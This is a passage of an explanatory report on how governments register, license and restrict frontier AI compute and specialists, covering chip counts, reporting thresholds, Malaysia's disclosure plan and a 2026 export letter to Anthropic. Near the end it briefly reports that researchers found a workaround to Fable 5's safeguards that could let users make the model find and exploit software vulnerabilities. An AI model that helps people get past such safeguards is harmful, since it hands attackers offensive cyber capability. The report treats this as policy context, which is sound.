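# From Voluntary to Mandatory Government Controls on Frontier AI Compute and Key Personnel

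## The two scarce inputs and the steps from request to compulsion

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. That work needs data, algorithms, computing power (compute) and people who know how to use it. Nobody can quickly increase the supply of compute or of these people. Governments have begun to count, steer and withhold both, by means ranging from requests to outright seizure. A control is mandatory if the law punishes refusal and voluntary if it does not, though a voluntary control may still involve other pressure to comply.

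### Compute and who holds it

Most compute comes from accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, which large data centres run by the tens of thousands. The common yardstick is one such chip, Nvidia's H100. *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The figure ignores memory and how well the chips work together, so it is a rough guide to what a cluster can do.

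Laws and licences use two other units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number, and rules about models usually count the total FLOP used in training. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is calculated from a chip's speed and the bit length of its operations.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, only 16 million were running. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at that date, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

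The owners are often not the users. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the group estimated what five leading developers had at their disposal in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company's |
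| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company's |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

The medians add up to a little over 6 million, well under half of what was running. Most of the rest served other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, and firms outside this group. A government that wanted to change what OpenAI can train would therefore have to deal with the companies that rent it computing capacity as well as with OpenAI itself. The figures also go out of date quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the chip designer Broadcom shipped Google-type accelerators worth 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's estimated fleet nine months earlier.

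### What limits supply

One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's most advanced production lines were still short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking the largest share. Capacity was also short for CoWoS, TSMC's process for packaging processors and memory in a single unit. Testing also slows production. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and the wait for new chipmaking tools has stretched to as much as eight months.

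Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) control 95% of the world's memory chip supply, according to *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. SK Hynix has reportedly sold all of its 2026 output. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and takes several years to start up, according to Sharma in CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

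Compute also requires electricity. The accelerators counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City, and a whole data centre draws roughly double what its chips do. Whether power or chips would run out first is disputed. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that an American national project could pool 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 and would need 7.4 gigawatts to run them in one place. They thought the government could find that much power because gas plants with 8.8 gigawatts of capacity were already due to open in 2027. Their estimate assumes ample money, political support and a government willing to move its own orders ahead of others', which a private developer cannot do.

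The figures on people are much poorer. Key personnel are the researchers, engineers and executives whom a government considers hard to replace, so the size of the group depends on who is judging. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reports that he described the market as a bet on a "medium-sized handful of people" and guessed in the same interview that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people could do such work. Altman was losing staff to a rival at the time and had a reason to call them replaceable, but nobody has a count that would prove him wrong. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) concluded that demand for AI specialists was growing faster than the supply from American universities, with the caveat that the government could assess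 demand only "to the limited extent" its data allowed.

### The steps

Governments have eight main instruments for getting hold of a scarce input or deciding who else may have it. In rising order of how much choice they take from the holder, they are:

1. **Voluntary register.** The government invites firms to list their chips, or specialists to list their skills, and so learns what exists and where.
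2. **Appeal or agreement.** It asks a firm or a person to do something, such as delay a sale or stay in a post, and relies on goodwill, payment or the prospect of something worse.
3. **Compulsory reporting.** It makes holders disclose what they have and how they use it, which gives it facts but no say over use.
4. **Licence.** It forbids an activity without permission, and can then refuse permission or attach conditions.
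5. **Priority order.** It obliges a supplier to fill one order before the others, which moves a chosen buyer to the front of the queue.
6. **Allocation.** It does away with the queue and decides how much each user or purpose receives.
7. **Direction.** It orders a person to do particular work, or a firm to put its resources to a particular use.
8. **Requisition.** It takes over the thing itself, or the use of it. The nearest equivalent for people is conscription.

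A single law can authorize several of these steps. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker, 2021) explains that the US Defense Production Act of 1950 combines industry surveys backed by subpoena with priority orders and allocation.

Few governments follow the list in order. The United States imposed broad licence requirements on chip exports to China in late 2022, but did not require American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until 2023. According to BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, it later repealed that reporting requirement. The European Union kept its own, which is strictest for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. The American measures came in this order partly because the export licences targeted a foreign rival and the reporting requirement targeted domestic firms. A government can apply measures near the top of the list to one group while applying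 only those at the bottom to another.

The level of compulsion can also fall and rise in a single document. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers for chip exports. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the department formally withdrew it only in November 2026, in a document that also created a worldwide licence requirement for chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese customers. About a week earlier, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At about the same time, Washington put Malaysia on a list of countries that need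 a licence.

Some measures are hard to classify as voluntary or mandatory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the Trump administration's framework for AI models a "de facto" licensing system when the government had not published the framework.

### Chips and people compared

Accelerators are physical goods, and their production and sale are recorded. TSMC knows how many it made, and Nvidia knows whom it billed. Customs offices record many of those that cross a border, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an open database of chip imports built from such records. The large data centres that house accelerators are usually visible in satellite images. Public counts are still inexact. Epoch AI's estimates leave out smuggled chips and unsold stock, and the range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its fleet.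 An official with the power to demand Google's records could close most of these gaps.

Chips are also easy to transfer from one user to another. SpaceX built data centres for its own models, then began renting part of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. The hardware did not have to move, and it ran just as fast for the new users.

A specialist can resign, emigrate, or stay and do the job badly. Bad work is the hardest of these for a government to deal with, because research goes through long stretches without results even when everyone is trying, and an official could rarely tell reluctance from bad luck. American law reflects this difference between people and compute to some extent, because the president's power to put one contract ahead of others excludes employment contracts.

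Even counting staff is difficult. The staff figures in Epoch AI's *AI companies* are "not necessarily measured consistently", since OpenAI's total includes support workers whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Job advertisements are no better as a measure of need. Epoch AI points out that one listing for a research engineer may produce one hire, ten, or none. A headcount would also be a poor measure of skill, which is what a government wants. Pay is a poor proxy for skill too, if Altman is right that a few companies are chasing "a few shiny names".

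Each input also changes how much of the other a developer needs. Researchers devise better algorithms, which halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by BlueDot Impact. But researchers need large numbers of chips to find those algorithms by trial and error. If a government secured the chips but drove away the researchers, its chips would lose value every year relative to its rivals' chips.

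### Three meanings of shortage

Officials and companies use the word "shortage" for three different conditions, and a control that relieves one of them may do nothing for another.

*A market shortage* exists when buyers want more than sellers will supply at the current price. Memory is the clearest case. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Such a rise should discourage buyers and attract new supply, but new plants take years to build, and the biggest technology firms have tied up future output in long contracts. The head of the Taiwanese memory company TeamGroup therefore expected that some customers would find nothing to buy in 2027, even if they were willing to pay.

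*A shortfall against a government's own purposes* can exist even when every buyer in the market gets what it pays for. The national project that Berg and Ho describe would use more compute than the whole world had at the end of 2025. The United States is far short of that, even though it has more than ten times as many data centres as any other country. Governments can also be short of people. Baker quotes an official American commission that named a "human talent deficit" as the government's most conspicuous weakness in AI. The specialists existed, but most of them worked for other employers. The size of such a shortfall depends on what the government wants to do, so it can grow suddenly if the plans change.

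*A bottleneck* is a lack of something that the input needs in order to be useful. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator combines two processor dies with eight stacks of memory. If a manufacturer has *D* dies, *M* stacks and room to package *P* units, the number it can finish is

*N* = min(*D*/2, *M*/8, *P*).

If each accelerator needs two dies and eight stacks of memory, a manufacturer with 2,000 dies, 6,400 stacks and room for 900 packages has enough dies for 1,000 accelerators but enough memory for only 800. It can therefore finish 800, and a government order that doubled the supply of dies would add none. Another 800 stacks would raise output to 900, at which point packaging would become the limit. Real supply chains depend on many more inputs. In December 2026 Broadcom named optical components and circuit boards among its constraints, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer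 Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026), and a shortage of either can delay finished products even when the chips are ready. People can also be the limiting input. Berg and Ho concede that very large training runs require trial runs that take time, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and required far more human effort than expected.

### Two aims of control

A government may control an input to get more of it for its own projects or domestic industry, or to leave others with less because it fears a rival or thinks AI development is going too fast. The same instruments serve both aims. Officials could use a register of large clusters to find capacity in an emergency or to identify which operators to shut down. BlueDot Impact describes a national chip reserve as a way to slow AI progress, with the state buying up hardware and leasing it out in a controlled way. A government that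 wanted faster progress could instead give the whole reserve to one laboratory.

The American licence rule of November 2026 is mainly a restriction. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that the rule is meant to limit China's use of American chips to train its best models. It applies to data centres that offer Chinese and certain other foreign companies more than 12 million TPP, the equivalent of about 750 H100s. But for the five countries it newly lists, including Malaysia, the rule exempts chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States and meet reporting requirements, so it also keeps supply open to those companies.

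Sometimes a government control restricts AI only as a side effect. In 2026 nine American trade associations asked the government to ensure that existing memory capacity reached makers of consumer goods, and the three big memory manufacturers replied that intervention would "distort" the market. The associations wanted cheaper parts for laptops, cars and medical devices, but if the government had agreed and moved production away from data centres, it would still have restricted AI developers. With people, the aims of keeping a skill at home and denying it to everyone abroad can coincide completely, as when an order stops a researcher from leaving the country.

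## Registers and reporting: from volunteered lists to compulsory disclosure

A usable register of chips or specialists records five facts about each entry: who holds the input, how much of it there is, where it is, what it is being used for, and when it could be reassigned. The first three may be enough to estimate national capacity, but an official who has to find 10,000 free accelerators quickly also needs the last two. For chips, the register often has to name both the owner and the tenant. For people, it has to record skill instead of quantity, and availability depends partly on whether the person wants to move.

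Holders know the most about what they have but also have the most reason to give misleading answers. Others, such as professional societies, customs offices and landlords, may already keep partial lists. But a landlord that rents data center space to server owners may know how much electricity a tenant uses without knowing which chips are in the racks.

Officials can learn almost nothing from a missing name on a voluntary list, because the person may have had nothing to report, never seen the form, or refused to answer. Legal penalties for refusal should reduce these gaps, but the government then has to define who must report, by what date and in what units, because firms will read the definition closely. It usually has to promise confidentiality as well.

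### Wartime registers of scientists

Canada's register began outside the government. Early in 1939, several professional bodies, including the Engineering Institute of Canada and the Canadian Institute of Chemistry, canvassed the country's engineers, chemists and other scientific workers. Each entry showed the kind of war work the person thought himself qualified to do, according to the Army Headquarters Historical Section's *Policy and Organization for Scientific Research and Technical Development* (1953). On 12 February 1941, the government adopted the register as the basis for its new Wartime Bureau of Technical Personnel.

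Unlike any ministry, the societies already knew who their members were. The Army Headquarters Historical Section noticed that fields with long-established societies, such as chemistry and medicine, coordinated their wartime research fairly early, while armament design, which had no such societies, remained disorganised for longer. Frontier AI researchers would be harder to register this way, because most belong to no common professional body and the best lists of them are in their employers' personnel files.

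Britain's Ministry of Labour opened its Central Register before the Second World War, with help from the Royal Society and the professional institutions, and had tens of thousands of names by the time fighting began. The American equivalent, the National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel, dates from 1940. Its staff sent out questionnaires and put the answers on punched cards so that clerks could sort people by skill, and they eventually enrolled several hundred thousand. British critics complained in the first months of the war that departments seldom drew on the Central Register. In the United States, the punched cards recorded what people had worked on but not how good they were, and the leaders of the radar and atomic bomb projects found many of their physicists through colleagues and former students.

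New Zealand went straight to compulsory registration in February 1943. The minister of industrial manpower, Angus McLagan, signed an order that gave people with scientific or engineering qualifications 14 days to register their qualifications and present work. *Scientists And Technicians* (1943), in the newspaper *Dominion*, reported that the order covered graduates, members of scientific and engineering institutes, and anyone who had passed an examination in at least one technical subject for a relevant degree. The order applied to women as well as men, and to students, foreigners and members of the armed forces, but not to practising doctors.

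McLagan's reason was that he could not find people with the particular training that new jobs required. He said some well-qualified men were serving in the ranks and others were doing unimportant clerical work. A society's canvass could easily miss such people, which is the best argument for making registration compulsory. The order did not assign anyone to a job, and governments used separate orders to bind scientists to their work.

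American law still provides for a volunteer list of this kind. Under section 710 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), an agency head can recruit and train a reserve of civilians to fill executive posts in an emergency. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, no such reserve is active, and the programme has a poor reputation after years of underfunding and mismanagement.

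### The semiconductor request of 2021

The US Commerce Department tried a voluntary survey during the chip shortage that followed the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2021 it asked chipmakers and their customers for figures on stocks, order backlogs, delivery times and production limits, with a deadline in early November. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said publicly that she did not want to compel companies to respond but would have no choice if they failed to comply. She could have used the DPA's authority to demand the information.

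More than 150 companies and other respondents answered, and the department published its findings in January 2022. The median chip user's stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021, so a short stoppage at one overseas factory could shut down an American production line. Chip plants were already running at more than 90% of capacity. The worst shortages were in older kinds of chip, including those used in cars and medical devices, and the main constraint was the number of wafers the plants could process.

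The survey identified the bottleneck, which was its main purpose, but was less useful as a register. Many manufacturers did not want to reveal their customers' business, and TSMC said its answer contained no customer-specific data. A median of five days' stock shows how thin supplies are across an industry, but an official who wanted to move chips between factories would need to know which factory had them.

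### Executive Order 14110

Two years later, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the same department to require reports on AI from two groups. Companies developing the most powerful general-purpose models, or showing an intent to develop them, had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

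Until the department set its own technical conditions, the first duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The second applied to clusters with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second if the machines were in one data centre and connected by fast links.

On 26 January 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, a company above either threshold would have had to declare its current activities and its plans for the next six months. Officials would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer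 and seven days to respond to any follow-up. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report, which would have given officials evidence that a blank return on a volunteered list does not.

Of the five facts, the proposed system would have recorded holder, quantity and location well, and present use only in part, through the training plans. It had no standard question about when a cluster would be free. The department estimated that the system would cover "between zero and 15" companies, a loose figure for eight months after a compulsory survey. Officials may have kept it vague to protect the survey answers, since the DPA forbids them to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence.

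That secrecy rule comes from section 705 of the DPA, which was also the legal basis for the reporting duties. Section 705 lets the president obtain information by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that the order exceeded this power. In her reading, Congress wrote the DPA to secure the supply of tangible goods, so officials can demand information only for that purpose. AI was not in short supply, and the order listed aims such as preventing fraud and discrimination that had little to do with defence. She thought a court might also ask whether Congress would have delegated a question of such economic importance without saying so clearly.

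The Institute for Law & AI memo, written while the order was in force, called the public objections "legally dubious" but conceded that the duty was unusual. Most earlier surveys under section 705 had covered an industry at a single point in time, and the last one on the American AI sector dated from 1994. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush had complained that peacetime surveys of this kind would intrude on American businesses.

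Mehra's case is weaker against the survey than against the permanent system. The aims she objects to come largely from the order's general statements of purpose, while the reporting section refers to national defence and critical infrastructure. In its proposal, Commerce also explained at length how makers of military equipment and cyber defences use AI models. Section 705 specifically mentions industry surveys. Quarterly reports without an end date are harder to justify under a power to conduct studies, though Mehra accepted that a president could demand disclosures if he tied them to specific foreign threats.

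No court settled the matter. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finalized its proposal. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The system covers model testing and has no equivalent of the earlier duty to report clusters.

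### Reporting duties in Europe and the American states

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of compute and the training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

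California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ training operations and put heavier duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows only 72 hours, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains. Some incidents must be reported within 24 hours.

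New York's law also creates a register, and the state has opened an online portal where large developers must sign up by the day the law takes effect. A first violation of the Act can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, wherever the developer has its headquarters. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the compute total includes the original training and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages.

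| Measure | Who reports | What they report | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; holders of clusters above 10²⁰ per second | Training plans, security and test results; cluster location and size | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice within two weeks; compute and training time on request | Applies since August 2025 |
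| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety frameworks; incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Registration and safety frameworks; incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Malaysian plan | Data centre operators | Chip imports, power use, sites and customers | Bill expected in 2027 |

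The European and state laws are meant to make models safer, and they are of little use for finding out where compute is. A cloud company with half a million accelerators has nothing to report under these thresholds if it trains no large model itself. Because of the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with few sales could also train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations without having to register in New York, although the Act's more basic duties would apply to it.

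### What the thresholds catch

An estimate of how many chips it takes to reach 10²⁶ operations can start from the November 2026 export rule's limit of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA equates this limit with about 750 H100s, which implies about 16,000 TPP per chip. TPP is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, so at 16 bits an H100 can perform about 1,000 trillion, or 10¹⁵, operations per second.

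No training run reaches that peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. If *C* is the total number of operations, *n* the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each and *u* the share of that peak the run achieves, the time required is

*t* = *C* / (*n* × *p* × *u*).

A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs 10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. It takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. With 100,000 chips, the same run takes about 29 days.

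| H100s at 40% utilisation | Days to 10²⁵ | Days to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 386 | 3,858 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 289 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

An owner of 10,000 H100s would therefore have to train one model on all of them for more than nine months to cross the American threshold, but for less than a month to cross the European one. The export rule begins to apply at 750 chips, which would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

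Executive Order 14110 set its cluster threshold by peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation, which works out at about 100,000 H100s. An owner of 90,000 could have trained a model above 10²⁶ operations in 32 days without having to report the cluster, though the duty to report training runs would have applied. The cluster duty would have covered 100,000 chips that were idle or answering users' questions, which the training-run duty would not have covered, and those are the chips a government might want in an emergency.

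Whether a cluster reaches the reporting threshold depends partly on how an operation is defined. Commerce's proposal counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excluded the higher speeds that chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. But it did not specify a bit length. An H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so an owner who trained at 8 bits could have reached the threshold with about 50,000 chips. TPP avoids most of this problem because it multiplies speed by bit length.

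A fixed threshold also covers more companies each year and exempts increasingly capable models. In September 2024 the department thought that 10²⁶ operations exceeded the training compute of all or nearly all models in use. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's estimated fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents could in principle have performed that many operations in less than two days, though no developer would put its whole fleet on one run. And if better algorithms really halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, a model that required 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would have required only about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, below even the European threshold. Biden's order told the department to update the thresholds regularly, but it would have had to do so often.

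### Malaysia's plan to count chips

Malaysia is trying to register AI hardware. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but importing them requires no licence, and data centres have not had to tell the government who their end users are. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market.

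The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the disclosure plan on 12 November 2026. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that he wanted to make sure companies used imported restricted chips in Malaysia and did not re-export them. The plan covers chip imports, power use, the location of each site, and the identity of operators and their largest customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The government previously looked at data centres mainly at the approval stage, but it now intends to monitor them throughout their working lives.

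Power use is a sensible cross-check on declared imports, but it cannot replace a count. If the accelerators at one site draw 50 megawatts, that is enough to run about 71,000 H100s at their rated 700 watts each, or 50,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s at 1,000 watts. Chips often draw less than their rating, and an official who sees only the bill for the whole site must also guess how much power goes to cooling and other equipment. A site that claimed 50,000 accelerators but used almost no electricity would warrant an inspection, but a gap of a few thousand chips could easily go unnoticed. Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

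Later that month he narrowed the plan. Operators will have to declare only chips covered by American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. That suits a government worried mainly about its standing with Washington, but it will not give Malaysia a full account of its own compute. American companies in Malaysia already have a similar duty, since their exemption from the US licence requirement obliges them to file monthly reports, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

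Customer names will be the hardest information to collect. Johari's ministry did not yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that firms which only house other companies' servers may know little about who uses them. Operators with large Chinese customers have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain an American licence, which requires checks on those customers' identities. Malaysia expects to put its data centre bill before parliament in 2027, so many operators will probably have to identify their customers to Washington first.

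## Voluntary agreements backed by the threat of compulsion

Companies often agree to requests they could legally refuse. More than 150 respondents answered the Commerce Department's chip survey in 2021, after Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she would compel them if they did not. Some would probably have answered anyway, out of goodwill or because they wanted officials to understand their problems. The rest had to weigh the inconvenience of answering against the chance of being ordered to.

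### What a threat is worth

Economists have studied this calculation mostly in the case of pollution. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who offers a polluter a voluntary agreement while both know that the legislature may impose a mandate if the talks fail. In the simplest form of the model, the mandate would cost the firm *M* and has a probability *p*. The firm will accept a voluntary cost *V* as long as

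*V* ≤ *p* × *M*.

If the mandate would cost $100 million and the firm thinks it is 30% likely, the firm will accept a voluntary cost of up to $30 million. If the probability falls to 5%, it will accept no more than $5 million. If a regulator asked for safety tests costing $20 million, the firm would agree at 30% but refuse at 5%.

The regulator can gain from a deal too. Suppose the firm could achieve everything the mandate requires for $80 million if it chose its own methods, and that protection rises in proportion to spending. With a 30% chance of legislation, a regulator who waits will get 30% of full protection on average. A voluntary programme costing $24 million would provide that much with certainty. Any deal between $24 million and $30 million would suit both sides, and the exact figure depends on who bargains better. But the firm would volunteer for full protection only if it thought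 the mandate was at least 80% likely. In an earlier version of the paper, Segerson and Miceli (1997) concluded that a more likely mandate generally leads to more abatement, and that a high enough probability makes the ideal level possible but not certain.

The formula assumes that an agreement removes the threat. If it only lowers the probability, from *p*₀ when the firm refuses to *p*₁ when it accepts, the firm should pay at most (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *M*. A firm that expected its cooperation to cut the chance of a $100 million mandate from 30% to 25% would pay at most $5 million, the same as if it could eliminate a 5% chance of the mandate. So a government that compels firms after they have cooperated gives others less reason to accept its next request.

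Another weakness of threatening a whole industry is that firms can free-ride. If enough firms clean up to satisfy the legislature, a firm that did nothing also escapes the mandate. Segerson and Miceli found that the temptation to free-ride can prevent an agreement. Dawson and Segerson were more hopeful in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (2000). In their model, where the threat is an emissions tax, some firms still have reason to join even though the others free-ride. The problem disappears if the government threatens one named company, which cannot rely on its competitors to comply in its place.

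Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, raised two further difficulties. Firms lobby the legislature that threatens them, so they partly determine *p*. Voluntary agreements also generally have no legal force, so a firm can sign one, wait until politicians lose interest, and then do less than it promised. Hansen (1997) warned that even some successful agreements could raise firms' costs and still leave society worse off. He found that a legislative veto would reduce that danger but not eliminate it.

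### The enforcement pyramid

In this model the threat is a single event that either happens or does not. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, described a graduated threat in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its wide base, where regulators do most of their work. If a firm does not cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and finally permanent revocation. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down. The regulator should rarely need the penalties at the top, because firms know it has them.

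The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter because a regulator that can only close a company down will hesitate to do so for an ordinary breach, and the company knows this. In the threat model, a 1% chance of a closure that would cost the company $1 billion justifies spending only up to $10 million on voluntary effort, while a 30% chance of a $100 million fine justifies spending up to $30 million.

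The pyramid works best when the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, so that each can learn how the other responds. It also requires the regulator to tell whether a firm is unwilling to comply or unable to. The more serious objection for AI is that if a product could do great harm within days, officials may not want to spend weeks on persuasion and warning letters, and starting near the top may be sensible.

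### The order of 2 June 2026

Events in the United States in 2026 offer a test of both ideas, although the government was trying to control access to AI models, not chips or staff. Executive Order 14409 set up the voluntary review in which developers may show the government new models before release. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had planned to sign a nearly identical order in late May and had invited top AI executives, but abruptly postponed the signing.

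The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model before other trusted partners received it, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order allows 30. This fits the bargaining over *V* in the formal model, and each day of delay is expensive for a developer with a new AI model to sell.

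The threat behind the request looked weak at that point. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. The order's opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the review, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). A developer reading the order on 2 June could reasonably have put the chance of a federal mandate that summer close to zero.

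### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one named company. The letter concerned two related models, Mythos and Fable 5. Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for public release and had allowed only a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and government bodies to test it. It had released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with added safeguards, to the public only days before the letter.

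A US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's account on Mondaq. The workaround could have let users make the model find unknown software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, because US export rules can treat access by foreign staff as an export.

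Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026), another law firm. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans, whose access the letter did not require it to block.

The department cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging or foundational technologies that national security depends on. The other was section 744.22(b) of the department's own export regulations. It lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

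Mayer Brown's lawyers found problems with both grounds:

- **The model as technology.** The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some item, and the letter did not name the item.
- **Remote access as export.** Users of Fable sent questions over the internet and received answers, and no software left Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had concluded that this kind of remote use was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it did not have that power yet.
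- **Worldwide reach.** The regulation on military intelligence applies to specific countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, whatever their nationality or purpose.

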